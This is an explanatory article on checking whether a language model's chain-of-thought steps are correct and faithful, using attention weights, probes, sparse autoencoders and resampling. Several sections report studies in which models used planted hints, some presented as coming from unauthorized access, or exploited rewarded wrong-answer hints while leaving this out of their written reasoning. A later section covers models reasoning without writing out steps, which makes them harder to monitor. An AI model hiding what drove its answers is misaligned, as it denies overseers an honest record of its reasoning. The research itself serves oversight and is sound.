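# Using attention patterns and feature activations to judge whether a language model's reasoning steps are reliable

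## What makes a reasoning step reliable, and what can be read inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People often have the model write intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and each step is usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that writing out the steps raises accuracy mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Developers now train "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains before they answer.

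The steps also give people something to check. A step can be false, or it can be true but play no part in the computation that produced the answer. Reading the text sometimes reveals that a step is false, but it often can't reveal that a true step went unused, so some researchers look instead at the numbers the model computes as it writes.

### Correctness, faithfulness and importance

A reasoning step is reliable if it is both correct and faithful. It is correct if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is faithful if it reports what the model actually used to compute the answer. A step's importance is how much the final answer or the later text would change if someone replaced or removed the step.

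For example, a model might be asked how many pens work if three boxes hold 12 pens each and 5 of the pens are broken. A good chain of reasoning has two steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 5 = 31. The table covers the first step, and its last column shows what happens if an experimenter replaces the 36 with 40 and lets the model continue.

| The step is | Total in the text | Answer | Answer after the total becomes 40 |
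|---|---|---|---|
| right and used | 36 | 31 | 35 |
| right and unused | 36 | 31 | 31 |
| wrong and used | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| wrong and unused | 38 | 31 | 31 |

A reasoning step is reliable only if it is both right and used. If the step is right but unused, the model gets 31 directly from the question, either by arithmetic inside its layers or from memory of similar problems, and the written 36 doesn't affect the answer. If the step is wrong but used, it is still faithful, because a reader who finds the 38 has found why the answer is wrong. If the text says 38 and the answer is still 31, the step is both wrong and unused, even though the answer is right.

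That last case sounds contrived, but it does occur. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a chain that gives the long side of a right triangle as 16 when the correct length is 13, and then uses 13 to work out the perimeter without any remark on the change. They call this silent error correction. (Their own definition of "faithful" also requires sound reasoning, so they would not call the wrong-and-used step faithful. The narrower definition asks only about use.)

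The last column of the table measures a step's importance, which can differ from its faithfulness. Suppose the model takes 36 from the text, but would have recomputed it from the question if someone had deleted the line. The model used the step, yet removing it doesn't change the answer. Or suppose a prompt contains a note that option C is right, and the model writes a long argument for C without mentioning the note. Rewriting the end of that argument might well change the answer, so the argument is important, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out the note that led the model to write it.

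A step's correctness also doesn't tell us how important it is. "Pens often come in dozens" is true but doesn't affect the answer, while the incorrect 38 can determine it.

Correctness is the easiest of these properties to label, but even its labels are not clear-cut. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, had people annotate chains of thought from three older models on general-knowledge questions. The annotators marked whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it stated a fact or drew an inference. They also marked whether a Wikipedia passage supported each fact and whether the earlier steps supported each inference. An irrelevant step did not count against the chain, and an inference could pass even if it rested on a false fact. For example, if a chain overstates the population of Texas, the conclusion that Texas has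 more people than California can still follow from the earlier steps.

Agreement between the annotators was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues made a separate set of the 18% of answers in which at least one step had no label shared by three of the five annotators. Annotators presumably agree more about arithmetic steps, but a detector of wrong steps can only be as good as the labels used to train and grade it.

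### Why reading the text is not enough

The right-and-used and right-and-unused chains contain the same words, so no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. This includes a text monitor, which is a second language model that judges the reasoning by reading it. A reader also cannot see a cause that the text omits. Experimenters have tried to measure how often such omissions happen by planting a cause themselves.

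Turpin and colleagues ran a well-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. When the bias favored wrong answers, the models justified them in detail, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

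In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. They slipped a hint into the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. They checked that the model had used the hint, then looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a class of hints that included answers from "unauthorized access" to a system, the figures were 41% and 19%. The chains that left the hint out were on average substantially longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

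Rewarding an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems at first made it more likely to mention the hints it used, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models came to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

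These percentages shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. The share of those cases in which the chain acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

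For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser criterion for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The results also depended on the grader. Over the same 10,276 cases, one automatic grader classified 69.7% as faithful and another 82.6%. The size of the problem is therefore quite uncertain, and some researchers dispute whether failing to mention a hint shows unfaithfulness at all. But even the model that acknowledged hints most often in Young's study left out the hint in about a tenth of the cases where it changed the answer.

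Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its tests were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. This limitation probably matters more than the choice of hints. On harder problems, a model may need its written steps because of how these networks work.

### How a transformer writes a chain of thought

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at a single token. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, and the running total at each token is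 called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, as are the other vectors the model computes.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities and samples the next token from them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

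Suppose the text so far ends in "36 − 5 =". To produce 31, the vector at the equals sign needs information about the 36 and the 5. The MLP cannot supply it, since an MLP works on one token's vector at a time, and so do the remaining operations in the layer, such as rescaling. Attention is the one place where the vectors of different tokens meet. In a standard transformer it is therefore the only route by which an earlier token's information reaches a later token's position. For a single head, the computation at token $i$ is

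$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $i$ is the position of the current token, $j$ is the position of that token or an earlier one, and $m$ runs over all positions up to $i$. The vector $x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream at token $i$, and $q_i = W_Q x_i$ is its query. The key and value at token $j$ are $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$. Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Each query and key vector has $d_k$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that the head gives to token $j$. The head adds the vector $o_i$ to the residual stream.

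Suppose a head at the equals sign can attend to only three tokens, "36", "5" and "−", with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results. A token with a large weight therefore contributes almost nothing if its value vector is tiny, which is one reason researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

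Some heads seem to specialise in using written steps. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which carry interim results forward from text the model has already produced. In a counting task, such a head puts its attention weight on "Step 4" as the model writes "Step 5".

The same architecture limits how much a model can work out without writing. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and, by attention, forward from earlier tokens to later ones. A late layer's output can reach an early layer only through a sampled token, which enters the first layer as new input. So if a calculation needs more dependent operations in a row than the layers can perform, part of it has to pass through the written text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for monitoring what models write on this limit.

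*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each and bounds the length of the longest path that does not pass through a readable token. Adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ operations in sequence, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the longest hidden path grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the bound, whereas each extra token the model writes allows another full pass through the model.

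This argument shows only that, on a hard enough problem, the text must carry some information that the computation uses. Korbak and colleagues add that people might not be able to decode that information, and that other relevant reasoning could stay hidden. The argument does not apply to easy problems. The pen sum needs two short operations, far fewer than one forward pass allows, so the architecture does not require the model to use the 36 it wrote.

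Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems open to monitoring are weakening. In one of its results, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link gains in unwritten reasoning to better initial training on text and some architecture changes.

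Some architectures would weaken the depth argument. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, so its depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. A latent-reasoning model feeds its vectors back in as input without turning them into words, so its hidden depth grows with every unwritten step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which counts depth slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, finds that no open-weight model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the company's more recent models.

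### Four signals from inside the model

Attention weights are the most direct signal, because the model computes them anyway. Each head produces a triangular table in which every token has a row of weights, one for itself and one for each earlier token. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 tables for a single text. To study reasoning steps, researchers usually pool the weights over all the tokens in a step, which gives a rough estimate of how much a later step, or the answer, draws on an earlier one.

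Activations hold far more information, but nobody can interpret a list of several thousand numbers by eye, so researchers use a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation $x$ and, in the simplest version, computes the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ that a step is correct. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on steps whose correctness they already know. An attention probe is a variant that learns its own weighting over many tokens, separate from the model's own attention. If a probe predicts correctness well, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with errors, such as the difficulty of the problem.

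Researchers try to split activations into sparse features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for a recognisable concept. To find them, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer list $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in $f$, so only a few features out of many thousands are active at once. In the pen problem, researchers might hope to find a feature for subtraction. A person or another model guesses each feature's name from the texts where it is active, and the guess can be wrong.

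An attribution graph links the features and tokens that contributed to one prediction and shows how much each contributed. The features usually come from transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate the input-output function of the model's MLP layers. In an example that Barez and colleagues cite, a graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" working alongside features for exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but doesn't match how the model had computed the sum.

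A signal that appears during a correct or faithful step may play no part in producing the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers need to intervene by changing an attention pattern, activation or feature and checking whether the output changes.

### How researchers score the signals

The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and converts it into logits, as the model normally does only after its last layer. If "31" already has the highest logit at the end of the question, before the model has written any steps, the answer may not depend on the steps. Pan and colleagues cite work that used the lens to find unwritten intermediate results in the middle layers, where they causally influenced the final answer. Finding nothing with the lens is weaker evidence, because middle layers may hold information in a form that the final conversion cannot decode.

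Most detectors of bad steps output a score, and their performance is usually reported as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case (say, a wrong step) scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off for the score, and is the average of the share of wrong steps the detector flags and the share of correct steps it passes. If 10 steps in 100 are wrong, a detector that passes every step has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

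The false positive rate at 95% detection is a better guide than either of those numbers to the burden of false alarms when a detector is used. It is the share of correct steps that the detector flags when its cut-off is set to catch 95% of wrong steps. If that share is 40% and 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, the detector flags 95 wrong steps and 360 correct ones, so only about one in five flagged steps is wrong.

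KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible next tokens $t$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. If a model gives "31" a probability of 0.9 with the step 3 × 12 = 36 in the text ($P$) and 0.5 without it ($Q$), and the remaining probability goes to the same single alternative in both cases, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Researchers can use this value to measure the step's importance.

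Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use the same quantity to measure unfaithfulness. For each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to derive it. They then compare the model's probability for the step given all the preceding text with its probability given only that set. Any extra dependence on the rest of the text counts as unfaithful, because those other lines are not part of the step's stated support. They also measure how much of the dependence is on steps that do not lead to the answer. Across mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, unfaithfulness in reaching the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but neither measure was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

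## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

Researchers can easily display attention weights by shading each word of a text according to the weight it received, and the darkest words look like the model's reasons for its output. By the late 2010s, many papers presented these heat maps as explanations. In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights do explain a model's output, and researchers still cite the resulting dispute when they argue about attention in much larger models.

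The models in the dispute were simple, mostly classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A common version, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to a final layer, which outputs a label such as "negative review". Each text therefore gets one list of weights, whereas a modern transformer produces a table of weights for every head in every layer.

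### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Deleting words one at a time gave a third ranking, which on most datasets agreed much better with the gradients than with attention. Gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and irrelevant words add noise to τ. But noise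 alone wouldn't explain why τ for the film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that handles each word separately.

For each text, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative review, the learned weights highlight "waste" in "what a waste of time", while the substitute weights highlight "was". With either set of weights, the model's output is 0.01, which is close to certainty that the review is negative. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words did change the output there, probably because those words settle the diagnosis.

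Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from substitute weights for three reasons. First, a trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace inserted weights that no trained model was known to produce. Second, the search for substitutes had few constraints, because an average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Third, an explanation can be good without being the only one possible.

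Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply included four tests. In one, they forced all the attention weights to be equal to see whether the models needed attention at all. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They argued that finding substitute weights that leave a prediction unchanged means little if the model barely uses attention, so they set both news datasets aside.

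They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to measure how much attention weights vary because of this randomness alone. For short sentences from film reviews, the copies had similar attention weights. For records of patients without diabetes, the weights already differed a lot, so Jain and Wallace's finding of very different substitute weights is less impressive there.

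They thought a fairer adversary was a whole model that computes its own weights, so they trained one to match the original model's predictions while keeping its weights far from the original's. This worked, although the weights differed less than those from the text-by-text search. Finally, they froze weights from several sources and used them to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help the classifier. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

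| Source of the frozen weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights did better than equal weights on every dataset. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews, even though the adversary classified those texts about as well as the original model. So the learned weights are not arbitrary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the adversaries exist, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its output. They think attention can still give a plausible account, meaning one that makes sense to a person. A plausible account is not enough to judge whether a model's reasoning steps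 are reliable.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the main recurrent model's label, even though the model often had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Some documents repeat the evidence, so removing the weight on one sentence doesn't change the label.

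They next removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder that mixed neighbouring words, the gradient order changed the label with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Repeated evidence can't explain this difference. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better.

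That last comparison matches what Jain and Wallace found with their simpler encoder, and it points to a likely cause. After a recurrent network has read the review, the vector at "was" may also contain information about "waste", so the weight on that position doesn't apply only to the word "was". The three papers show that attention in small recurrent classifiers is a noisy measure of importance and a poor way to find the words that decided a particular prediction. None of them tested a transformer or a model that generates text.

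### Why a weight is not a contribution

A more general reason for caution, which applies directly to transformers, is that the attention weight only partly determines how much a token contributes to a head's output. Token $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, whose length is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ times $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. A token with a larger weight can therefore contribute a shorter vector than a token with a smaller weight.

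| Token | Attention weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |

A heat map would show A as the main input, but B contributes about 21 times as much.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT, a transformer that analyses text rather than generating it. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the special marker that separates two passages. The team found that these tokens contribute little because their transformed vectors are short. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they tended to cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports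 the same mismatch in GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, where tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors.

The length of a contribution doesn't show how much it affects the output either. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and a contribution may point in a direction that later layers may not use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore multiplies the weight and the value by a gradient, which measures how much the next token's logit depends on each entry of the head's output. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, two families of open generative models, this method did well at finding tokens whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding tokens that are enough to preserve it.

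The weights can also be irrelevant when the value vectors are alike. If two tokens have the same value vector $v$, then $0.7v + 0.3v$ and $0.3v + 0.7v$ are both $v$, so swapping the weights has no effect on the rest of the model. This probably explains some of the harmless substitutions that Jain and Wallace found, since a recurrent network spreads the same information over many words.

Attention weights are even harder to trace through multiple layers. Suppose a late token gives 0.1 of its attention to the "36" in "36 pens" and 0.8 to "pens". If "pens" gave 0.9 of its own attention to "36" one layer earlier, the indirect route through "pens" has a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but a map of the later layer shows only the 0.1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how much one token can affect another by multiplying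 the weights along each route through the layers, summing over heads, and then adding up all the routes. Because this is only an upper limit, a heavily weighted route may still carry no useful information.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token holds useful information. Transformers commonly learn to put the excess weight on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

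Sinks are very common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did, and the share was almost the same in the chat version. Even on random tokens it was 91%. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. No sinks appeared, which supports the idea that sinks absorb surplus attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the same combination of large weights and small values in several other models.

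In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token, so all the other tokens, including every reasoning step, would share the rest. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Of the tokens they plotted, the first has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore has little effect most of the time and a considerable effect after an apostrophe, even though its average attention would go mostly to the first token.

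Some sinks may contribute to the model's computation, so it may not be safe to delete them and read only the remaining weights. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Others had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same information to many positions at once. The two kinds look the same on an attention map. It is unclear how common the second kind is in language models.

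### Does the dispute carry over to generative models?

The arithmetic applies to any transformer, but it doesn't show whether moving attention in a generative model changes its predictions. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested this on four small models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. Average attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 50 places back gets about 90% less attention than one 5 places back. Dangal and Shakya suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) pass context forward across that gap. If so, giving them more attention should improve the model's use of earlier text.

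They added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the score of every function token before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, in all heads and layers. Then they checked that attention had moved. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens five places back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. (These are relative increases. The experiment did not move 16–24% of all attention.)

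| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Better at 10–30 tokens, slightly worse at 40–90, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse, by up to 5 percentage points |

The predicted improvement did not appear, but inserting new commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, and that average attention mostly reflects a computation rather than causing it. The comma result is weaker than it looks because the random words, unlike the commas, could be inserted anywhere.

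The main result has gaps as well. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but much of the missing improvement is at 40 to 90 tokens, where the shift may have been smaller. Even at five tokens, the 16–24% rise in attention is modest, since a $\delta$ of 2 multiplies a token's term in the softmax by about 7.4. They report the outcome in percentage points of "degradation" but don't define the word for this experiment, and elsewhere they use it for both falling attention and worsening predictions. Applying the same push to every head could also easily help one head and disrupt another.

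Dangal and Shakya's retrieval test is inconclusive. Each model read four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5%. OPT's better score is what we would expect if attention and retrieval were linked, because its attention falls off more slowly, but Dangal and Shakya read the result as evidence against a link. Both models also did better at longer distances, where average attention is lower. That is stronger evidence against a link, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

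All four are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. The test passages came from Wikipedia and were at most 512 tokens long. Such text rarely requires a model to carry an interim result from one step to the next, as a chain of thought does. A null result here is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models.

There is also direct evidence that moving attention can change a model's behaviour. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added the same kind of constant in every head and layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but targeted the tokens of an instruction. Across 15 tasks, this steered the model at least as well as the other methods they tried. The effect of attention seems to depend on which tokens receive it and what their vectors contain.

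Whether attention weights explain what a model does should also depend on which heads they come from. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces a shift since 2019 from displaying attention maps to disabling individual heads and measuring what changes. An early study of this kind switched off each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. This method can mislead when two heads do the same job, because removing either one has little effect. Still, it tests a claim about a specific head, which an average over all heads cannot do. Researchers who study chains of thought have similarly looked for "receiver heads" that focus on a few earlier sentences, and have suppressed attention to a sentence to see what changes later in the text.

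## Do attention patterns show which steps the answer depends on?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) looked for the sentences that steer a long chain of thought and tested whether attention patterns could be used to identify them. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they kept one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 chains average 144 sentences, and each sentence counts as a step.

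Twenty chains is a small sample, but each chain required about 14,000 continuations because Bogdan and colleagues had the model generate 100 from every sentence.

### Importance by resampling

Testing whether attention shows which steps matter requires a measure of importance that doesn't use attention. An older method stops the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and measures how much the distribution of answers has changed since the previous sentence. This method favours calculations and gives little credit to the sentences that chose them, because the model often can't give the right answer until it has done the arithmetic.

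Bogdan and colleagues resample instead. For sentence $S_i$, they cut the chain just before it, let the model write a different sentence $T_i$, and let it continue to an answer $A'$. They also collect continuations that keep $S_i$ and end in an answer $A$. With 100 continuations of each kind, the importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

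The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ removes continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one. A small language model turns both sentences into vectors, and the pair counts as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. Without this filter, almost all the continuations used would repeat a sentence such as "3 × 12 = 36", and the comparison would show little about it. However, for predictable sentences, fewer than 10 of the 100 continuations may remain, which makes the estimate noisy.

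GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common, at about a third of the total. But the types that mattered most, as measured by resampling, were sentences that set out a plan and sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less.

One of the 10 problems shows why. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with a shortcut: each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settles on the shortcut, the share of continuations that reach 19 falls steadily. Sentence 13 suggests converting the number to decimal, and the share jumps. The model then works out

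$$6 \times 65{,}536 + 6 \times 4{,}096 + 6 \times 256 + 6 \times 16 + 6 = 419{,}430,$$

which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and therefore has 19 binary digits.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two begin converting the whole number, and both lead to the right answer. The other three lead to a wrong answer, even though one of them correctly gives the first digit as 0110, the fact that exposes the mistake. The older method misses sentence 13 because a model that has only proposed a conversion still can't answer 19.

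Resampling can understate a sentence's importance if the model writes the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure a sentence's resilience by resampling repeatedly until its content stays out of the chain of thought.

### Receiver heads

To turn attention into a score for each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues take one head at a time. They average its attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives a table of sentence-to-sentence attention. For each sentence $s$, they then average the attention it gets from later sentences at least four places away. The result is a list of scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for the $n$ sentences. A head that concentrates on a few sentences has a list with a few tall spikes, which they measure by its kurtosis:

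$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_s - \bar{v}}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A bell-shaped spread of scores has a kurtosis of 3. If a head gave all its attention to one sentence out of 100, the kurtosis would be 98. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads.

Receiver heads are fairly stable. Each head's kurtosis, computed separately on two halves of the problems, correlated at 0.67 between the halves. The top 16 heads also tend to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But heads picked at random correlate at 0.45, so most of this overlap isn't special to receiver heads.

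Some of the attention a sentence receives may be due to its position. An early sentence shares the attention from the sentences just after it with few others, while a late sentence always shares attention with many. But a late sentence is on average closer to the sentences that follow it, and heads attend more to recent text. Bogdan and colleagues discuss both effects and found no sign that they overturn the results, but their only correction was to ignore nearby sentences.

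Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks get the most attention from receiver heads. Plans and expressions of doubt are also the most important by resampling, but replacing a self-check usually does little to the final answer. Across individual sentences, the rank correlation between receiver-head attention and a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, is 0.22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 chains, so the link is probably real, but it is weak. If both scores were roughly bell-shaped, the sentence with more attention would be the more influential of two random sentences about 57% of the time.

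In a five-day project on invented criminal cases, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found nearly the same correlation, 0.23, between the average attention a sentence received and its importance for the verdict. Most of the important sentences received less attention than average. Attention went mainly to recent sentences, whether or not they were important. This part of the project seems to rest on five cases and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the match with 0.22 could be luck. The important sentences in the criminal cases mostly recalled facts instead of stating plans, which suggests that the prominence of plans is partly a feature of mathematics.

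Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its receiver heads by switching them off. They ran 32 problems 16 times each and compared the damage with that from switching off other heads in the same layers.

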